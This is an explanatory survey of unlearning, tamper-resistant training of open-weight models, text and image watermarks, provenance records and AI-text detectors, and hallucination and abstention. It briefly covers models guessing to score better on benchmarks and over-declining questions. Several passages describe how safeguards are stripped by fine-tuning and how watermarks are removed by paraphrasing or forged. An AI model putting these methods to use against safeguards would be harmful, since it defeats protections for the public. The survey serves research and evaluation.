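When someone asks a company to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (the "right to be forgotten"), the company can easily delete the records from its training data, but this doesn't change a model it has already trained. To remove the records' influence, the company can train a new model without them. Researchers call this the gold standard, but it is so expensive that it is impractical for every request, though a company could handle many requests in one batch. There are cheaper methods that come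 with proofs, but nearly all of them are for simpler kinds of machine learning. The company could also add a filter that stops the model from mentioning the person, which may be what they care about most, but their data would still be in the model.

Even retraining a model without the unwanted data, the gold standard for unlearning, removes only what the company can find and list. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains. The model might still draw something very like him, because models generalise from other material. A developer can likewise delete a particular paper on designing viruses, but the general idea of how to make a toxic molecule is spread over many texts, and no single record contains it.

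A rule meant to achieve one of these goals may therefore achieve another. An erasure request concerns the data a company holds and may have nothing to do with what a chatbot writes, so an output filter may not satisfy it. A company's promise that it has deleted the source files does little for someone who wants certain outputs to stop. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, though they accept that it can help. They add that lawyers still disagree about whether Article 17 applies to trained models.

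Their argument is strongest where someone wants a guarantee. For safety, a large reduction in an ability may be worth having even without a guarantee. The results on filtering and distillation suggest that developers can sometimes remove much of an ability, even one spread over many documents. Neither set of results shows that a particular person's data has been removed.

### Training against later tampering

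In tamper-resistant training, the developer assumes that someone will fine-tune the model after release, simulates this during training, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round, the program makes a temporary copy, attacks it with several steps of fine-tuning, and measures how much of the safeguard is left. It then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. A second term, as in unlearning, keeps the model useful:

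loss = λ₁ × (average safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary text)

The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The second term is essential because a model overwritten with noise would resist tampering perfectly but be useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of safety loss matters a great deal. When they trained the model to make the attacker do badly at its task, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. When they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, the defense eventually held up through the whole simulated attack. However, a real attacker can continue for more steps than the simulation covers.

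TAR's developers reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning across as many as 26 kinds of attack. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, and retested both TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

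The retest of RepNoise used the same model, code, data and settings as the original, but shuffled the order of the training examples, which the original code had not done, and repeated the attack five times. The defence failed in some runs. Shuffling also defeated TAR, as did other small changes, such as using a different fine-tuning program or slightly changing the format of the test questions. An attacker could find such changes by trial and error, without understanding the defence.

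These methods may still make attacks harder, so Qi, Wei and colleagues don't dismiss them. They compare a safeguard to a safe rated TL-15, which means it withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker's tools and the length of the test, which a claim that a model is simply "tamper-resistant" leaves out.

### How long resistance lasts

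Newer defences have the same trouble with time. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen of them, twelve published since 2025. Some try to stop harmful training from making progress. Others are meant to make it ruin the model, so that the attacker is left with a harmful but useless model. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.

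Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used a deliberately simple attack, fine-tuning each model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes at one of three learning rates, and measured the results at 21 points along the way. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the final scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

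One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout, though not on every model. In several other runs, the defender partly succeeded because the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. But the attackers in this study only trained for longer, without adapting to the defence or changing their data, so a cleverer attacker should do at least as well.

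*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more freedom. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences such as TAR. For each pairing of model and attack, it searched through 40 trial settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could have picked models that agreed to everything but could no longer do much. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, though a high score doesn't prove that the answers were correct.

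Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In outside tests, the best defence has resisted only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. At the pace of O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their own filtered models, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes on two high-end chips. Steps are a rough unit, since one step may process 32 or 64 examples and larger models need more computing power for each, but the order of magnitude is discouraging. The evidence that the filtered models resist for longer also comes from their developers' own tests, so it deserves some of the same caution.

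*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. The last row of Łucki and colleagues' results is an example.

It also takes only one person to remove a safeguard, because that person can upload the altered model for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Tamper resistance therefore has to stop the most capable person who tries to remove it. Even if it fails to do so, it may still prevent accidents, such as a business weakening a safeguard while adapting a model to its own work.

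### Whether to publish the weights

Open weights have large benefits even if none of these safeguards work. People can adapt a model without its developer's permission, which spreads power over the technology more widely. Outsiders can also examine the model, and Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the leading edge at the time. Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues all needed models whose weights they could change, so without open weights the public would probably know much less about how fragile unlearning is.

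Releasing a model's weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and went back to the old version after finding that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Some harm from open models is already serious. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

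Casper and colleagues discuss staged release as a compromise. The developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and changes the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. This should catch faults like GPT-4o's, which show up in ordinary use. It is less likely to reveal what people will do once the developer can't monitor them, and users who can only send prompts can't try tampering with the weights.

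To judge whether an open-weight model is safe to release, a developer has to strip out its safeguards and measure what it can then do. Weak tamper resistance matters less if the stripped model gives little help with serious harm. If it gives a lot of help, no current method of unlearning or tamper-resistant training is strong enough to make release safe against a capable attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents, as of 2025, that the leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models can do without safeguards.

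How urgent the problem is depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues give a lag of 6 to 12 months, and Hossain and colleagues say "only several months". Neither team measured it, and the research behind the first estimate dates from 2024 and 2025, so the lag could now be shorter or longer. If it is still under a year, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model protected by classifiers will probably be available in an open model without them within about a year. Governments and companies could use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. Withholding a model's weights protects little if an equally capable model is already free to download, so the decision matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

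## Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

When a model's safeguards fail, or someone removes them from a downloaded copy, other people encounter its output without knowing where it came from. Watermarks, provenance records and detectors can help them find out. A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the content itself. A provenance record is a signed note in the file about who or what made it. A detector looks for ordinary differences between human and machine writing, so it works even if the generator added nothing to the text.

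### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a text watermark that many later studies use as their test case. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The software turns the previous token into a number with a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input in a repeatable way.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list.
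3. It adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With a δ of 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" were equally likely before watermarking and only "large" is green, the model writes "large" 88% of the time. But if "Obama" had a 99.9% chance of following "Barack" and is red, its chance falls only to about 99%. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words are plausible.

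Anyone who knows the hash function and the list procedure can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. A person who has never heard of the lists will use green tokens about γ of the time. For a text with *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the test is:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation that chance would produce. In a text of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5, chance gives 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the text has 130, *z* is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* is above 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

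That error rate assumes green counts follow a bell curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that *z*-scores produce more false positives than expected. In the example, the bell curve puts the chance of 130 or more green tokens at about 1 in 90,000, while an exact count gives about 1 in 75,000. Repetition can add more false positives than this approximation does. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography gains a green token each time it repeats the name, so the detector should count each pair of tokens only once.

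### Why short, predictable or edited text weakens the signal

The example text is 65% green, so *z* equals 0.3√*T*. A passage of 40 tokens scores 1.9 and one of 100 tokens scores 3. A passage needs 178 tokens to reach the threshold of 4.

The watermark is harder to detect in predictable text, because the model has little choice of words. After "The quick brown fox", a person and a model will write the same words, and forcing the model to write something else would spoil the sentence. Computer code, mathematics and plain facts often leave as little choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small model and detected the watermark in 98.4% of them. They detected it in all of the three quarters of passages with the most freedom in word choice. The passages they missed typically repeated human writing that the model had memorised.

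Replacing a token can remove evidence from two checks, its own and the next token's, because each token's list depends on the token before it. If someone replaces 20 scattered tokens in the 200-token example, about 40 checks fall back to chance. The expected green count drops to 124 and *z* to 3.4, so the detector no longer flags the text. Stronger watermarks survive more editing. In a 1,000-token text where every token is green, even an editor who knows the lists would have to change about a quarter of the tokens to avoid detection.

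### Text watermarks in commercial chatbots

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, pairs them off, and keeps the one in each pair with the higher secret random score. The winners meet in further rounds, each with new scores, until one token is left. A detector checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high scores. With two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random scores, so the watermark doesn't systematically favour particular words.

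Google tested a text watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses, some marked and some not. The rates at which users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, small enough to be due to chance. On a smaller model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token. These results are good evidence that watermarking need not annoy users or slow the model much. The live test didn't measure how often the detector finds the watermark after people have edited the answers. The watermark also makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

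In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for users in the European Union. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that new transparency rules there require machine-readable marks. The results below are OpenAI's own published figures on how editing affects the watermark. According to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, OpenAI set the detector to aim for a false-positive rate of 1%.

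| Text tested | Share of watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, on subjects such as psychology | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, on subjects such as psychology | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any edits | About 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

The rates are much lower for mathematics and, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, for cooking recipes. A student who changes one word in four would usually escape detection, even without knowing anything about the watermark.

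TextGrain detects fewer watermarked 200-token texts than Kirchenbauer and colleagues did in 2023, even though it allows over 300 times as many false positives. Better models may be part of the reason. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models and in models trained on human feedback, which leaves less room for a watermark. Companies also choose weaker watermarks to protect the quality of their models' answers.

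A 1% error rate is high for a tool anyone can use, and OpenAI is limiting access to approved researchers and expert organisations for now.

### Watermarks in images and audio

A picture has millions of pixels that software can change slightly without anyone noticing, so it can hold a stronger mark than a paragraph. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google marks its images. One neural network adds the mark after the picture is generated, and another checks for it. The mark can also carry a short message, such as which model made the picture.

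Gowal and colleagues at Google tested the company's image watermark, in a version offered to partners, against other published methods. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and altered the images in many everyday ways, such as compressing them. Google's detector missed the fewest marks on average, and human raters noticed the fewest flaws in images with Google's mark. This is a company's test of its own product, and an average over everyday changes doesn't measure resistance to someone trying to remove the mark. The researchers call perfect security impossible and say they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They expect their threat analysis to apply to audio too, but their experiments cover only images.

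In 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how to strip Google's SynthID watermarks from images and add them to others. Google denied this, and Weatherbed's (2026) answer in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really."

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026. By then Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026). These totals don't measure how well the marks survive. A public detector is much more useful than a private one to a journalist checking a photograph, but it also lets attackers test whether they have removed a mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly users can query a detector, which would slow such attackers down.

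### Why a determined attacker can remove a watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. The attacker needs:

- **A judge of quality.** The attacker can tell whether an altered output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
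- **A way to make random changes.** Each change has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and enough changes in a row can lead to any other good answer fairly quickly.

To remove a watermark from a text, the attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the text is no worse, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text no longer depends on the original. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag at most 1% of texts unrelated to its secret key, so the attacker's text now escapes detection with a probability of about 99%. A lower false-positive rate makes escape more likely. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking method the developer used.

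Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2, using much weaker models to alter the text. The average *z*-score for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method fell from 6.2 to 1.6. For all three watermarks, the average ended below the level that 5% of unmarked texts would exceed. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated the originals only slightly better than the altered texts. The attack also removed two image watermarks.

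Both assumptions are plausible for a school essay. The attacker can accept any essay that would earn the same grade, and a chatbot can estimate the grade. If a question has only one correct answer, the attacker can't make random changes, but the developer can't hide a watermark in the answer either.

The assumptions are less secure in specialist work, where an attacker may have no judge as good as the model that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues reply that the watermarked model can grade its own answers, and they expect judging to get easier as models improve. The theorem also leaves open how many changes a real document would need, which has to be found by experiment. The attack doesn't preserve meaning, so it is of little use to someone who needs to keep a particular text or picture nearly unchanged.

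The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified changes, such as copying, compression or a limited number of edits. Such watermarks can still keep machine-written text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

Attackers may not need an attack as elaborate as the theorem's. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used a second model to repeatedly paraphrase watermarked news articles of about 300 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection of the green-list watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar and at least 70% high marks for preserving the content. An attacker may also want to hide the removal itself, which *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

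### Forged watermarks and generators that leave none

An attacker can also add a watermark to human-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a small watermarked model a million times and used the word pairs in its output to estimate the green lists for 181 common words. A person could then write sentences that looked watermarked by choosing words from those lists. The detector had separated human from machine text almost perfectly, but it nearly always scored the forged text as more machine-like than the real machine text.

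Someone could forge a watermark to make an abusive message look like the work of a particular company's model. SynthID-Text's watermark should be harder to forge, because in Dathathri and colleagues' experiments its random scores depended on the last four tokens instead of one. An attacker therefore has far more combinations to learn. They still list forgery as an unsolved weakness.

The software that picks a model's tokens usually adds the text watermark, and anyone running a downloaded open-weight model can leave that step out. Some developers of image models train the watermark into the weights instead, but it then has to survive further training, which the safeguards in the previous section mostly did not. People can also use an unwatermarked model to paraphrase a watermarked model's output and remove the mark. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that watermarking can prevent misuse only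 if every major generator uses it.

### What a signed record proves

A provenance record stores information about a file alongside the file's content. The main standard, Content Credentials, records how a file was made and edited. It comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to add these records to photographs from its built-in camera app.

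When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash of the image, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. It puts the hash in the record with details such as the device, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record or the picture since.

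A valid signature on a provenance record doesn't prove that the record is true. A camera would give a genuine signature to a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made picture. A dishonest company could sign a false statement, and someone who stole the key could sign anything. The record is only as trustworthy as the signer, but it identifies a signer whom others can hold responsible. Unlike a watermark, the signature is also hard to forge without the key.

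Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a website that compresses uploaded images may drop it. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip such data by accident and can trivially remove it on purpose. OpenAI also warns that edits and format changes can break a record, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

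A missing provenance record doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated. The picture may come from an AI system, an older camera, or a new camera whose record was dropped by a website. So OpenAI's image-checking tool gives no definite answer when it finds neither a record nor a watermark. Using watermarks and records together helps because a watermark can survive a screenshot, and its hidden message can point to a stored copy of the lost record.

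### Detecting AI text without a watermark

A detector that gets no help from the generator has to rely on differences between human and machine writing. Sadasivan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such detector can work. They measure the difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. At any threshold, the share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging over all thresholds gives:

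AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would then catch at most 21% of machine texts. It could catch 90% only if TV were at least 0.89.

The bound holds for every detector, but it doesn't specify TV for a real chatbot. Sadasivan and colleagues found that TV shrank as models grew, in tests with artificial data and with GPT-2 models from 2019. Today's chatbots write far better, but their developers train them towards a particular style, which may keep their text distinguishable from human writing. A user who wants to avoid detection can ask for a different style. The bound also doesn't rule out watermarking, which works by increasing TV.

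Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the pessimistic conclusion applies to one sample at a time. As the number of samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. One sentence gives a TV of 0.2, while a hundred independent sentences give about 0.96, enough for an almost perfect detector.

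This reply is convincing for an account that has posted hundreds of messages. It is less convincing for a single essay, because the sentences aren't independent and a student may have written some and copied others.

Detectors' error rates vary with the model, the subject and the writer. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, an OpenAI detector built for GPT-2 caught all the machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 60% of it after paraphrasing. Such figures go out of date quickly because each new model writes differently. Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors do poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and may wrongly flag work by non-native speakers more often. A school would need error rates measured on writing like its students' and on text from current models.

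Even a fairly good detector would flag the work of many innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 40 essays, about ten of them by innocent students. An accusation can do serious harm, and an innocent student has no easy way to disprove it. Digital Trends describes a professor at Texas A&M University who wrongly failed an entire class for supposedly using ChatGPT.

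### Labelling, tracing and catching people who hide

Watermarks and signed records work well when the maker wants the content labelled. A news agency can sign its photographs, and a company can mark everything its image generator produces. Readers can give weight to a label they find, but they can't treat unlabelled content as human-made. Text labels are also imprecise. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* points out that textGrain can show that an AI system was involved, but not how much of the work it did.

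Tracing content to its source requires more information than a yes-or-no answer. A signed record can list the device and the edits, and an image watermark can name the generator, as long as nobody has removed them. TextGrain carries no link to a user, account or conversation, which protects privacy but prevents OpenAI from using the mark to find whoever produced a scam letter. A company could instead store every answer and search for matches, but it would have to keep its users' private conversations. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of this matching fell from 100% to below 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing. Matching also made it simple to accuse someone falsely, because a teacher could ask the chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay, and the stored paraphrase would then match the original.

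None of the three tools can reliably catch people who hide their use of AI. Watermarks catch people who copy and paste without editing, which may be what most users do, so they are useful for estimating how much AI text is in circulation. Detectors can flag accounts for review when there is plenty of text to examine. Neither provides enough evidence to punish a student over one essay, and someone who paraphrases the text or runs an unmarked model will usually evade both.

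## Reducing false statements

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such errors happen without an attacker, so a developer needs to know how often the model answers ordinary questions falsely and how often it gives no answer.

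### Why predicting text produces falsehoods

Pretraining teaches a model to assign realistic probabilities to text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) apply the same idea to statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. They prove that a calibrated model must make errors about arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as what a stranger had for lunch.

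Suppose the training data contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will then concern people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. A calibrated model has to give such statements about 20% of its probability. But it can't work out the dates, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false. A model that only repeated its training data would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give zero probability to about a fifth of real birthday statements.

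Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If *s* is 20%, *N* is a billion and δ is zero, the model must err at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8% because the third term is much larger.

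*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original version of the bound also needs an assumption about how likely the unseen facts are. Without that assumption, the bound weakens as the training data grows and eventually rules nothing out.

The theorem fits some errors better than others. Most capital cities appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites and in other people's references, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that those errors are not statistically necessary and that a different design might avoid them. Developers who remove duplicates to limit memorised text can accidentally make false statements more common, because this may leave more facts with a single mention.

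A second theorem covers errors that come from a poor model. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are true, half are random false ones, and the model's own probabilities are used to tell them apart. The model's error rate when it generates text must be at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus some terms that are usually small. If it misclassifies 5% of the statements, at least about 10% of what it generates will be wrong. In one example of an error from a poor model, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

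All this applies to base models. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" far more often than its training text did, which reduces errors and makes it a less calibrated predictor of text. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show calibration getting worse after post-training, although OpenAI measured it on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

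### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could remove more of these errors than it does. One reason it doesn't, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that developers choose between models using tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give less credit for "I don't know" than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

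Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the question. If *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.2 and should answer. Under ordinary scoring, the first model would expect 0.6 from answering and would guess every time.

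The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in Nature) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

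This account explains the incentive convincingly, but it doesn't prove that test scores are the main reason models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor, so developers don't always follow the incentive. The proposed tests would also differ from normal use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a penalty but keep guessing otherwise.

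### What "inevitable" means

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach a stronger-sounding conclusion. They consider a numbered list of models that a computer program could generate, broad enough to include every existing model at every stage of its training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. With a slightly different definition of the truth, each gets infinitely many wrong.

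Xu and colleagues use "inevitable" to mean that for any model, somebody could define a set of right answers that it fails to match. Their proof constructs those answers to contradict the models' outputs, and nothing suggests that right answers in medicine or history are determined that way. They also count any failure to give the correct output as a hallucination, including a failure to finish an impossibly long task. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length that uses two characters. If each string is 50 characters long, the list has more than a quadrillion entries, so no chatbot will complete it, but it needn't say anything false.

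*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but points out that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but a user will ask one of them only about once in a million questions. The paper proves that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

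The method in the proof simply memorises questions and acceptable answers, so "enough" data means examples of nearly every question that users might ask. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings of lower-case letters and spaces alone. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the amount of data can be huge, and say that they aimed to rebut Xu and colleagues' claim of inevitability, not to propose a method. The proof is therefore a good answer to that claim, but a developer can't use it to predict an error rate.

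A simpler way around all these theorems is for the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it has limited use. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable because models can abstain, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. The practical question is therefore how many useful answers a system must give up to avoid false ones.

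### What abstaining gains and costs

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on every SimpleQA question, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it declined many questions, giving about 56 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also about six fewer right ones. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

A developer can also add a check outside the model. In February 2026 the team had four leading models answer each question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The percentages below come from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

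| Model | Right / wrong / unanswered, no check | Right / wrong / unanswered, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, which would count against it on an ordinary leaderboard. It needs two answers and a comparison for every question, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes in both answers. Stating the penalty also helped. When the question said that a wrong answer would cancel out a right one, GPT-5's score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check. But with a penalty of 3 or more, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

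These questions are much harder than most of what people ask. One asks for the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The table therefore doesn't show how often these models mislead people in everyday use. All four models date from 2025, but the website Live in the Future relays a result for a newer one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got a record 57% of questions right on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate can't refer to all its answers, since most were right. If it refers to the questions the model failed to get right, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to a little under 40% of the test.

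In other tests, some models have made fewer false statements than models with similar knowledge by abstaining more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each showed correct basic knowledge of 38.8% of the subjects. Llama made false statements about 30% of them and Gemma about 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that can't answer should at least tell the user where to look.

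A model can also decline too many questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist, and six models described them as real in 7% to 73% of cases. The models that most often declined these questions also tended to decline more questions about real things, so part of their caution was indiscriminate. The models had an average error rate of 16% when asked directly whether something existed and 33% when asked what it meant. A user who doesn't suspect that a term is invented will usually ask what it means.

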